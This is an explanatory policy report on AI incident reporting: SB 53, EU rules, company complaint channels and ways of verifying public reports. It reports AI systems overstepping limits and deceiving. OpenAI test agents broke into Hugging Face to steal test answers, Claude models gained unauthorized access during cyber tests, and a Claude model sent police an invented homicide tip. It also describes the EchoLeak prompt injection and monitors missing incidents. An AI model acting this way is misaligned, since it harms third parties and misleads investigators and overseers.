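A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

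Most incidents in AIID would not qualify under this law. For example, a retiree's loss of $50,000 to a deepfake scam would not be reportable. CalMatters (2025) reported that critics complained that the definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out disinformation and discrimination.

Deaths linked to chatbots are less clear-cut. The law's definitions don't include "loss of control", so a family could argue that a chatbot that encouraged a suicide was out of its developer's control. OES would probably disagree, since the phrase usually refers to a system that escapes or resists the people running it, but a lawyer could still report the death on that basis in good faith.

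Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers that break the law risk civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Members of the public have no duty to report and no deadline, so they can also report old incidents.

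### What happens to a public report

OES "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public, so it could legally leave a public report unread.

Cal OES does not seem to have published its procedure for checking public reports. On its portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, it invites developers and the public to submit reports confidentially. The page has no information on how staff verify reports, how many have arrived or what came of them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), lists how to sort incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

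The required items do not include the name of the reporter, the developer or the model, though the portal may have fields for them. Without the reporter's name, OES could not ask the reporter follow-up questions, as VAERS staff do after serious reports. The law also does not require OES to send a public report to the developer for a reply, as the consumer product agency does with complaints. But the developer may be the only one with logs that show what a model did, so OES would often need its help to check a report.

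Reports to OES are exempt from the California Public Records Act. OES and the state Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A State of California register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists that date as the first deadline and shows no report filed so far.

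### The California Report

The reporting system follows advice that Governor Gavin Newsom requested from a group of academics in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, expanded the bill based on the group's recommendations, according to a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

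Bommasani and colleagues cited VAERS as an existing model, along with systems for aircraft, vehicle and cybersecurity incidents. They called it "critical" to weigh the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them, but did not propose a way to do so. They also cited an estimate that a federal agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory reports of cyber incidents.

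They identified three main challenges: defining which events to report, paying for staff to investigate them, and getting people to report at all. Their lesson from vaccines was about under-reporting, since some evidence suggests that many people don't report vaccine reactions even when they are required to. None of the challenges involves reports prompted by lawsuits.

To deal with unreliable reports, they proposed starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because overly inclusive criteria "risk drowning signal in noise". But they also hoped the system would find harms nobody had anticipated, which is difficult if it accepts only events that legislators have already imagined. The CDC investigated RotaShield after 15 illnesses, far fewer than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

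### An incident below the threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

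The definition makes that plausible. Nobody seems to have been injured, and an event without injury qualifies only if it involves deceiving the developer and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Late amendments had limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

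The hack also shows why a government might want reports from outsiders, since a channel limited to developers would miss anything a developer had failed to notice. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

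California may widen its definition. The state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, called for advice on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced state recommendations, not yet law, that included expanded incident reporting. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of the most serious cases.

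The wording would determine how much this increases the risk of lawsuit-driven reports. Few people with injury claims will have seen an agent escape from a company's test environment. But if "loss of control" came to include any case where a model ignored its developer's safety rules, many people suing over chatbots could argue that their conversations qualified.

### Reporting duties for companies

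Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death can qualify, even if no one lost control of the system. Companies have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other incidents.

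The duty may have little practical effect for some time, because a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, according to GovAI, but presumably under the Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. People outside a company can't file an Article 73 report, but they can complain to a market surveillance authority if they think someone has broken the Act's rules.

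New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires developers to report incidents. An earlier version covered incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. They call for cheaper ways to report and strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

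The federal government is designing a channel for AI companies as well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces this to an October disclosure, in which Anthropic itself told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

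When only companies can file reports, law firms can't, but lawsuits can still affect what gets reported. Like drugmakers, companies covered by Article 73 might have to report harms they learn of from lawsuits. A company sued over a death would have to decide whether its system "directly or indirectly" led to it. To be safe, companies might report every such claim, and the number of reports would then rise with the number of lawsuits. The authorities would hear about very few claims if companies reported only the ones they accepted.

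### Would law firms file reports in California?

A law firm has little to gain from filing with OES. Unlike VAERS reports, California's are confidential, and the annual summary will be anonymized, so a firm could not use them to show that reports about a particular company are rising. It would get more attention from a lawsuit and a press release.

Lawyers still have some reasons to file. A lawyer may believe that the state should know about a dangerous product. A report might also prompt an official investigation, which could uncover evidence that helps the client. And the reporting provisions don't forbid people to publicize their own reports, so a law firm could announce that it had reported a chatbot to California's emergency office, which would sound serious even though it would prove only that the firm had filed a report.

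If a law firm filed many reports, the annual total could change greatly. Suppose developers report five incidents in a year and a law firm sends 40 reports about chatbot deaths. The total would be 45 if OES reviewed all of them and counted each as an incident, but five if it reviewed only the reports it is required to review. The total could also rise because OES had hired more staff and read more of the public's reports.

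Outsiders would not be able to find the cause. Researchers could look for lawyers' reports in VAERS and FAERS because the files are public, but nobody outside government can search the California reports. OES could give separate totals for reports from developers and from the public without identifying anyone, but the law doesn't require this. Even those totals would not show how many of the public's reports came from law firms.

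### Using the reports in court

People who file a report can keep a copy and try to use it in their own lawsuit, but it would add little to their case because it only repeats what they already allege.

Other people's reports are harder to get. OES can refuse a Public Records Act request from a journalist or a law firm. But that exemption doesn't by itself create a privilege to withhold reports in court, and SB 53's reporting provisions don't mention subpoenas or discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other. A plaintiff could therefore ask a developer for its copy of a report, or try to subpoena OES. If the developer or the state objected, for example by citing trade secrets, a judge would have to decide. Reports could also become public if OES passed them to legislators, since the provisions don't explicitly require recipients to keep them secret.

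A developer's own report would be far more useful to a plaintiff than a report from the public. If a company told the state that it had lost control of a model and that someone had died, it would find it hard to deny this in court. Companies that expect lawsuits therefore have a reason to interpret "critical safety incident" narrowly, and the $1 million maximum penalty may be small compared with the damages they could face. Litigation could lead to more reports from the public and fewer from developers. GovAI proposes trying safe harbors, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. Depending on the terms, these could make it harder for injured people to use a company's report against it.

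## Reports collected by AI companies

People can also report a harmful answer or a dangerous flaw to the company that made the AI system. The company often has the best evidence of what its system did, but it may become the defendant if the reporter sues.

### Complaints, bounties and published accounts

Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. The frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 explicitly describe a channel for reporting problems. The other five developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, may have channels that their frameworks don't describe.

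The most basic kind of report is a complaint about something a system wrote or did. Anthropic gives users an email address for safety problems, and OpenAI has a platform for reporting incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that people who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets staff find the chat.

Sidhu and colleagues count eight of the 11 developers as offering bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws. Most bounties cover security holes, such as a way to read other customers' data. Anthropic also has bounties for weaknesses in its models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules. It runs these programs privately through HackerOne, a commercial platform for such reports. Bounties suit researchers who can reproduce a flaw, but they offer little to a user who was harmed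 once and can't make it happen again.

Companies also publish accounts of incidents. Anthropic issues a safety document with each new model and a risk report every three to six months. In October 2026 it also published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers what its staff saw in tests and internal use, not customer complaints. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior in September, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In their summaries, Sidhu and colleagues don't mention any developer that publishes the complaints it receives, so most complaints probably stay inside the companies.

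### When the recipient may be sued

The agencies that run VAERS don't sell vaccines. They have some conflict of interest, because the government is the defendant in the vaccine compensation program, but anyone can read the reports they receive. An AI company reads the complaints about its own product, judges whether they are valid and decides whether to share them with anyone else.

A user's complaint can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose a user tells a company in March that its chatbot encouraged him to hurt himself, and in June another user dies after similar conversations. The second user's family can request the March complaint and use it to argue that the company knew of the danger.

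The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. An earlier warning that test agents could get onto the internet would help the state make that argument, though a record showing that OpenAI had investigated and acted on the warning could help the defense.

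Companies therefore have a reason to make complaints hard to file and to avoid writing down what they conclude. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents, and that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of their findings. But companies also need complaints to find out what is wrong with their products, and a company that ignored a warning may look worse in court than one that responded.

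Outsiders can't easily tell which incentive is stronger. If one company publishes 12 incidents in a year and another publishes two, the first may have the more dangerous product, or it may have searched harder and been more candid. AI companies have more discretion over what they disclose than drugmakers, whose legal duty to report is much broader.

A law firm with 200 clients might send an AI company 200 complaints so that the company can't later deny knowing about the problem. This would not distort a public trend, because the public never sees the complaints. But the company's staff would have to deal with them, so an unrelated report about a new danger might wait longer for an answer. The company might also send anything that looked like a legal claim to its lawyers instead of to the engineers who could fix the problem.

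### What a company's records can confirm

VAERS staff depend on doctors and hospitals for records, but an AI company can often check a report against its own records. If a user complains that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a drug and supplies the conversation ID, staff can read the exact reply, or find that no such reply exists, which would expose a forged screenshot. The same check works on 200 identically worded complaints from a law firm, which could still refer to 200 real conversations.

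Finding out *why* a system did something takes more information. Ezell and colleagues studied this problem for AI agents, which act through tools such as web browsers. They group the possible causes of an incident into three kinds:

- system factors, such as faulty training data or poor standing instructions from the developer;
- contextual factors, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with malicious text;
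- cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misinterpreting information. (The term is a way of classifying failures and doesn't imply that an agent thinks as a human does.)

One incident can involve all three. To tell them apart, an investigator needs several kinds of records.

| Records | What they contain | A question they could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages and other inputs, the model's written reasoning, its replies and actions | Did hidden text on a web page change the agent's task? |
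| System documentation and access | The exact version and settings, training methods, a log of changes, sometimes access to the model itself | Did last week's update cause the problem? |
| Tool information | The tools available, the agent's permissions, what it did with them, error messages | Could the agent spend money when its task did not require it? |

Ezell and colleagues would put only some of this in the incident report, such as the version of the system, a description of the tools and a redacted log. Developers would keep the rest and give it to investigators on request. For serious incidents, investigators might also need to rerun the same version of the model under the same conditions.

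The paper's main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public advisories describe what happened but leave out details that would show why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Logs and the model's written reasoning could help settle this, which would make it easier to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate. The written reasoning is imperfect evidence, though, because it doesn't always match how the model arrived at its answer.

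Even a company with complete logs can miss an incident. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

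Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Reviewing 9.2 million transcripts required some automation, but a Claude model might fail to recognize bad behavior by another Claude model. The fourth incident was found only because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to somebody else, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see them.

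### Deleted logs and closed files

A company can check a report only while it still has the log. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in May 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for some approved customers unless the law required it.

Such limits are a problem for slow-moving disputes. Michael Lines, whose case is in AIID, sued OpenAI 15 months after the alleged harm. If a service had deleted its logs after 30 days, a plaintiff like Lines would have to rely on whatever he had saved himself. The two-year exception helps only when the company has noticed something wrong. The first records to be deleted are those of harms it failed to notice, which are the harms outside reports are most useful for finding.

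People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, so a company that kept every log for years would put all its users' privacy at risk for the sake of a few investigations. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep full logs for an initial period, extend it when an investigation needs more time, and store logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

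Privacy also makes it harder for relatives to report. A mother who is worried about her adult son's conversations may not have the conversation ID, and the company has good reasons not to show her the chat. The company also lacks some of the evidence. Users may be the only ones who know which accounts they connected to an agent or what software was on their computers. When people run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, the developer normally has no log of what it did.

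The most serious limit is that outsiders can't check the company's answer. If a company tells a family that it reviewed the logs and found nothing wrong, the family usually has to accept that or sue. Ezell and colleagues found no secure, dedicated system for sharing detailed incident data. They expect that regulators will often be the only outsiders allowed to see confidential records and may lack the expertise to analyze them. They suggest releasing part of the data to the public or giving oversight bodies periodic reports on trends. Either would let outsiders see more, although a company could still influence what they see by choosing which incidents to investigate.

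### Sending reports to more than one company

Many jailbreaks work on several models, so a researcher who reports a flaw to only one company may leave users of other companies' products exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system of coordinated disclosure. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules when testing. Companies would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not just security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to all the companies and other organizations the flaw might affect.

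This would reduce a company's control over what happens to a report. A developer would find it harder to ignore a warning that its competitors had also received, especially if they had fixed the flaw. But the proposal is designed mainly for third parties who look for flaws. It would do less for people who have been harmed, because a family usually can't demonstrate what happened the way a researcher can repeat a jailbreak, and needs the company's records to prove it. Wider distribution would also multiply the work caused by a bad report, since every recipient would have to assess it.

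### What happened to curl's bug bounty

AI has made plausible reports very easy to write. The software project curl found this out earlier than most. It makes a free tool for transferring data over the internet, installed perhaps 30 billion times in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Although curl isn't an AI company, it accepts reports of security flaws from strangers through HackerOne, as many AI companies do, and it used to pay for valid ones.

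During 2025 and early 2026, curl received a growing number of worthless reports written with AI. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People admitted it on three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough. On February 1, 2026, curl closed its bug bounty.

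The poor reports soon stopped being a problem, but the number of reports kept rising. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that almost every report now involved AI and that most were very good. Between 15% and 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, a slightly higher share than in 2024, before the flood. Ending payments may have deterred people who hoped for easy money. But AI tools were also improving, so it is impossible to tell from curl's experience how much of the change came from closing the bounty.

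Good reports can also overwhelm a small team. Stenberg (2026) reported in *The pressure* that by late May curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At a confirmation rate of 15%, reviewers have to read six or seven detailed reports to find one vulnerability. They then have to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending almost all of his days on this work.

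The curl team responded by accepting no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He expected a backlog when it ended, but none arrived. In the first week of August, curl received seven reports, about the usual number, and one was a confirmed low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

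curl could probably afford the break because several people with similar tools often find the same flaw, so a report lost in July may come from someone else in September. The victim of a harmful conversation may be the only person who can report it. The flood also contained valuable reports. curl planned to fix 22 vulnerabilities in its October release, which it brought forward by a few weeks because one of them was "rather significant", as Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, explained.

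curl's reviewers can at least test a claim, because the program's code is public. Its policy is also to publish the full exchange about each report afterward, which lets outsiders judge how the project handled it. An AI company that received thousands of machine-written complaints would have neither of these advantages unless it could match each complaint to a log. It would also find it easier to reject valid complaints as spam, since nobody outside could see what it had thrown away. Rejecting everything written with AI would be unfair in any case. A person with a genuine injury may use a chatbot to describe it, just as people with genuine errors in their credit files use software to complain to the CFPB.

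### The false tip in Philadelphia

An AI system can also file a false report when nobody has asked it to. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder on July 18, 2026. Anthropic had set the model to think up and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of the pages had a police tip form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

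The police site marked the tip as spam and kept it in its records, but did not forward it to the police. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it for more than two months. Anthropic then found it in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date on which Anthropic told the police.

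| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds it in its logs | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, and it notified the police nine days after that. If it had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it might never have found out. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

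The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but that doesn't justify relying on filters. A frightened witness might send a tip just as short and vague, and a filter strict enough to stop every invented tip would probably stop some real ones too. The police couldn't recognize the tip as Claude's until Anthropic told them, but they could then find it in their records within days.

Anthropic disclosed the incident voluntarily, but it chose how to present it. Its report doesn't name the police department or the other organizations involved. Anthropic explains that some of them asked not to be named, that names could expose weaknesses in their systems, and that it left out other details for the same reason. It describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. The public learned more from the police department's own statement, in which the department referred to "real victims,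 grieving families" and urged technology companies to prevent false submissions. If the form had belonged to an open injury database such as VAERS, the model's story could have been recorded as another report, and only Anthropic's logs would have shown that no patient existed.

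## Intake and verification steps for AI incident reports

Nobody could have known from reading the Philadelphia tip that an AI model had invented it. An open channel will always receive some reports like that. Its operators can still ask for a little more information when a report arrives, check the details that can be verified, and discourage people from reading too much into the totals. Some of these steps have already been used in drug safety or consumer protection, while others are only ideas.

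### When a report arrives

The easiest step is to ask who is reporting and what they stand to gain. An intake form can include questions about whether people are reporting for themselves or someone else, whether anyone involved has a legal claim or expects to make one, and whether anyone paid for the report. FAERS has a code for lawyers, and the CFPB now tells third parties to disclose their part in a complaint, but neither step identifies lawyers' clients who file their own reports, so a question about legal claims is more useful than one about occupation. Some injured people will fear that disclosing a lawsuit will count against them, and some will have lawyers who told them not to discuss it. They should be able to answer "prefer not to say" without affecting how staff handle the report.

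A form could also ask whether the event is already public. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems. Only Google's system and that of CERT, a center that coordinates responses to software flaws, asked whether the reporter had gone public or was about to. The answer would help an analyst recognize when publicity had prompted a rise in reports.

The database should then publish litigation-associated reports with a mark that users of the data can filter on. If FDA had rejected such reports, it would have lost the docetaxel reports, which described a real harm. FDA had to use an algorithm to find lawyers' reports before it could compare its signals with and without them, and a mark at intake would make that much easier. However, some readers will take the mark to mean that a report is false. The mark also can't show why a report was submitted.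 According to Brennan, FDA's officials attributed peaks in litigation-associated reports to well-publicized safety actions by regulators, so an official warning and a lawsuit may both contribute to the same increase in reports. The officials named advocacy groups and industry-sponsored programs as other influences, and the database should mark reports from those sources too.

Conversation logs are the best evidence most chatbot users can offer. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for cases of AI systems pursuing goals their users did not want, and relied on posted transcripts. Some posts contained a share link, which opens the conversation on the chatbot's own site and which they argue nobody can doctor. Others contained screenshots, which are easier to fake but can show what an AI agent did outside a chat window. Even a genuine log can come from a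 staged conversation, so the form should ask for the whole conversation, not just the worst reply.

The version and date matter because, as Atherton and McGregor point out, a product can change substantially while keeping its name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know where the user was and whether the user was on the company's own website or using another firm's product built on the same model. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

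None of this should be compulsory. People lose access to accounts or delete conversations that upset them, and relatives of someone who has died may never have had the password. Long forms also put people off, and one in the survey has 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields and an optional longer path of up to 30. It asks at the start whether the report involves sexual abuse images of children and directs those reporters elsewhere, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime.

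Removing duplicates takes more work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reduced 895 credible reports to 698 incidents, so counting every report would have made the total 28% too high. Their software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if the texts were similar enough. Finally, the team reviewed 14 viral incidents individually.

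Software that detects duplicates by comparing wording could mistake 50 of a law firm's clients for one if the firm describes them all with the same template. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem: accounts of separate self-driving car crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. Matching on the person, the date and the conversation ID would be safer. The database should link suspected duplicates instead of deleting them, so that staff can undo a mistake. It should also give a common batch number to all the reports one sender files in a short period. AIID already links related reports by adding later sources to an existing incident, but it has no equivalent of the batch number.

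Limits on automated filing are harder to get right. Besides checking phone numbers and email addresses, the CFPB plans to verify postal addresses, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. NerdWallet's *It Just Got Harder to Make a Financial Complaint (And Get Relief)* adds that someone who files for another person must prove the relationship. That could stop a bot, but it also burdens a daughter filing for her elderly father. The CFPB intends to write guidance for such filers. One critic quoted by National Mortgage News worried about "vulnerable populations who already face barriers to accessing the financial system". An AI database could instead limit each account's daily reports and offer law firms a separate bulk upload that requires them to identify themselves. It should not ban AI-written text, because that text may describe a real injury.

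A warning against false statements is easy to add but probably achieves little, since it can't deter people who believe what they write. A harsh warning can also frighten honest people, so the wording should make clear that being wrong about the cause is not an offense.

### Checking what the report says

An AI company can usually tell whether a conversation in its own logs took place. With the reporter's consent, the database could send the company the conversation ID and ask only whether the reporter's copy matches the company's log. On the day the report arrives, the database should ask the company to preserve the log before it is automatically deleted. Hospital records, police reports and share links can corroborate other parts of an account without the company's help.

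Checking records against original documents catches mistakes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a collection of incidents involving AI agents, in which AI models compared each record with a primary source. The models corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. The paper also describes a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and concluded that human error was the cause. An organization's investigation of its own mistake is not fully independent, though here the broadcaster was blaming its own people.

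Companies may not want to help, because plaintiffs could use their written statements against them. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could make products safer, but it would give an outside database no information. A company might find it easier to answer a narrow question about whether a log matches than to explain what went wrong.

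The company should also get a chance to reply within a fixed period, as manufacturers do on SaferProducts.gov, where the replies mainly caught reports that named the wrong firm. An AI company could point out that a user had been talking to a rival's model or an imitation app. Confirming that someone is a customer is much less useful, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good complaints from bad ones. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that the agency sent companies about 5,984,100 complaints in 2025. In about 5,416,600 of those cases, or nine out of ten, companies confirmed a commercial relationship and closed the complaint with an explanation or relief. Sharing a conversation ID so that the company can reply also reveals the reporter's account to the company, so reporters should be able to decline and still have their report published.

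Published records need separate levels for what someone alleges, what another source corroborates, and what a court or regulator has formally found. AIID already words these differently, but counts of its incidents combine them. The levels should apply to each part of a report, since a log may prove that a conversation took place while the injury and its cause remain allegations. AIID's taxonomy of technical failures similarly labels each cause "known" or "potential". Such labeling takes considerable work. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, AIID had more than 750 incidents, and people had applied that taxonomy to only 188. Levels also favor people with money, because a family that can afford a lawsuit is more likely to obtain an official finding.

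When a record turns out to be wrong, the database should show what changed, when and why. If staff withdraw a report, they should leave a short notice in its place, without names. AIID does this for duplicates by redirecting a retired entry's address to the surviving one. VAERS staff asked Laidler for permission to delete his Incredible Hulk report, and the public learned of it only because he talked about it. Settlements complicate withdrawals because a company could agree to pay only if the report is withdrawn. The database could refuse to withdraw a report unless someone shows that it is inaccurate, but that would keep some people's stories online against their wishes.

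### Reading the totals

Anyone who publishes a trend should also publish the code, the search terms and the list of excluded reports. Goodman and Nordin found at VAERS that without such a list, nobody can tell how far litigation affected a study. The download date should be published too, because later edits to the database can change the counts. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company's incident count can change when editors merge two names for it, even if no new incident has occurred. The main drawback is that a full dataset of personal accounts may identify people, and some would not report if they expected that.

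Once litigation-associated reports are marked, analysts can run each analysis with and without them in minutes. The two results give a range, and neither is free of bias, because removing the reports can hide a real harm and including them can create or mask a signal.

Analysts should also look for a measure of how much the AI systems were used. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month of their study as in the first. Posts that appeared to report such behavior rose only 1.7-fold, and posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction 1.3-fold, so more online discussion alone is unlikely to explain the increase. But post counts measure only attention, and people may also have been giving AI agents far more work by the last month. Only the companies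 know how much, and they may regard each version's monthly use as a trade secret. Publishing it in broad ranges would be a reasonable compromise.

A signal that passes these checks still needs a controlled study, as the RotaShield and thimerosal signals did. Companies often release a new version to some users first, which would let researchers compare users who have it with those who don't yet. They would need an outcome that doesn't depend on who chooses to report, such as hospital admissions among users who agree to share their records. Such a study might take a year or more, but regulators don't have to wait for it before acting. CDC recommended a pause on RotaShield while its evidence was still incomplete.

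### Two hundred reports from one law firm

Suppose a law firm sends an AI incident database 200 reports about one chatbot in a week. In each report, the firm says that long conversations with the chatbot reinforced a client's delusions. Forty reports include full logs, 130 contain only a statement, and the other 30 are second reports about clients already covered in those 170.

Staff give all 200 reports a batch number and a litigation mark, then link the duplicates, which leaves 170 cases. They ask the law firm for logs in the 130 cases that have none, and ask the AI company to preserve any records it holds. The company has ten business days to check the other 40 logs. Suppose it matches 32 to its own records, doesn't respond about five and finds no record of three. Staff ask for the original files in those three cases and find that one client had edited the chatbot's replies. The other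 two clients may have since deleted the accounts they used.

| Cases | What the database publishes |
|---|---|
| 32 | Conversation corroborated; injury and cause alleged |
| 5 | Alleged, with a note that the company did not reply |
| 2 | Alleged, with the company's denial |
| 130 | Alleged, no log supplied |
| 1 | Notice of withdrawal, with the reason |

If 12 of the 32 clients also send hospital records, the database can list those 12 clients' injuries as corroborated. None of the 32 cases would have an official finding or establish that the chatbot caused an injury.

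Suppose that before the batch arrived, the database held 400 reports about this chatbot, 20 of them about delusions, and 2,000 reports about other chatbots, 80 of them about delusions. An analyst could calculate four proportional reporting ratios (PRRs).

| Reports from the batch included | Reports of delusions | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 400 (5%) | 1.3 |
| All 200, as they arrived | 220 of 600 (37%) | 9.2 |
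| The 169 cases not withdrawn | 189 of 569 (33%) | 8.3 |
| Only the 32 with matched logs | 52 of 432 (12%) | 3.0 |

Removing duplicates and the altered log barely changes the result. The 32 matched cases alone more than double the ratio because no law firm looked for people who had used the other chatbots, even though all 32 conversations took place. Verification removes false reports, but it doesn't correct for stimulated reporting. Only the mark lets the analyst see how much of the ratio depends on the lawsuit.

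The analyst can conclude that at least 32 people had conversations of this kind and that 12 of them had a documented injury. Those counts could justify an investigation even without a ratio, but they don't establish that delusions are becoming more common or that this chatbot causes more of them than its competitors.

The logs may also show that one version of the chatbot appears more often than expected. If that version handled half the chatbot's traffic in the period, we would expect it in about 16 of the 32 conversations by chance. If it appeared in 25, the version might have been worse, or the firm might have advertised for people who used it. A sensible next step would be to ask the firm how it found its clients, and then to compare users who received that version early with users who received it late.

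### Do checks silence injured people?

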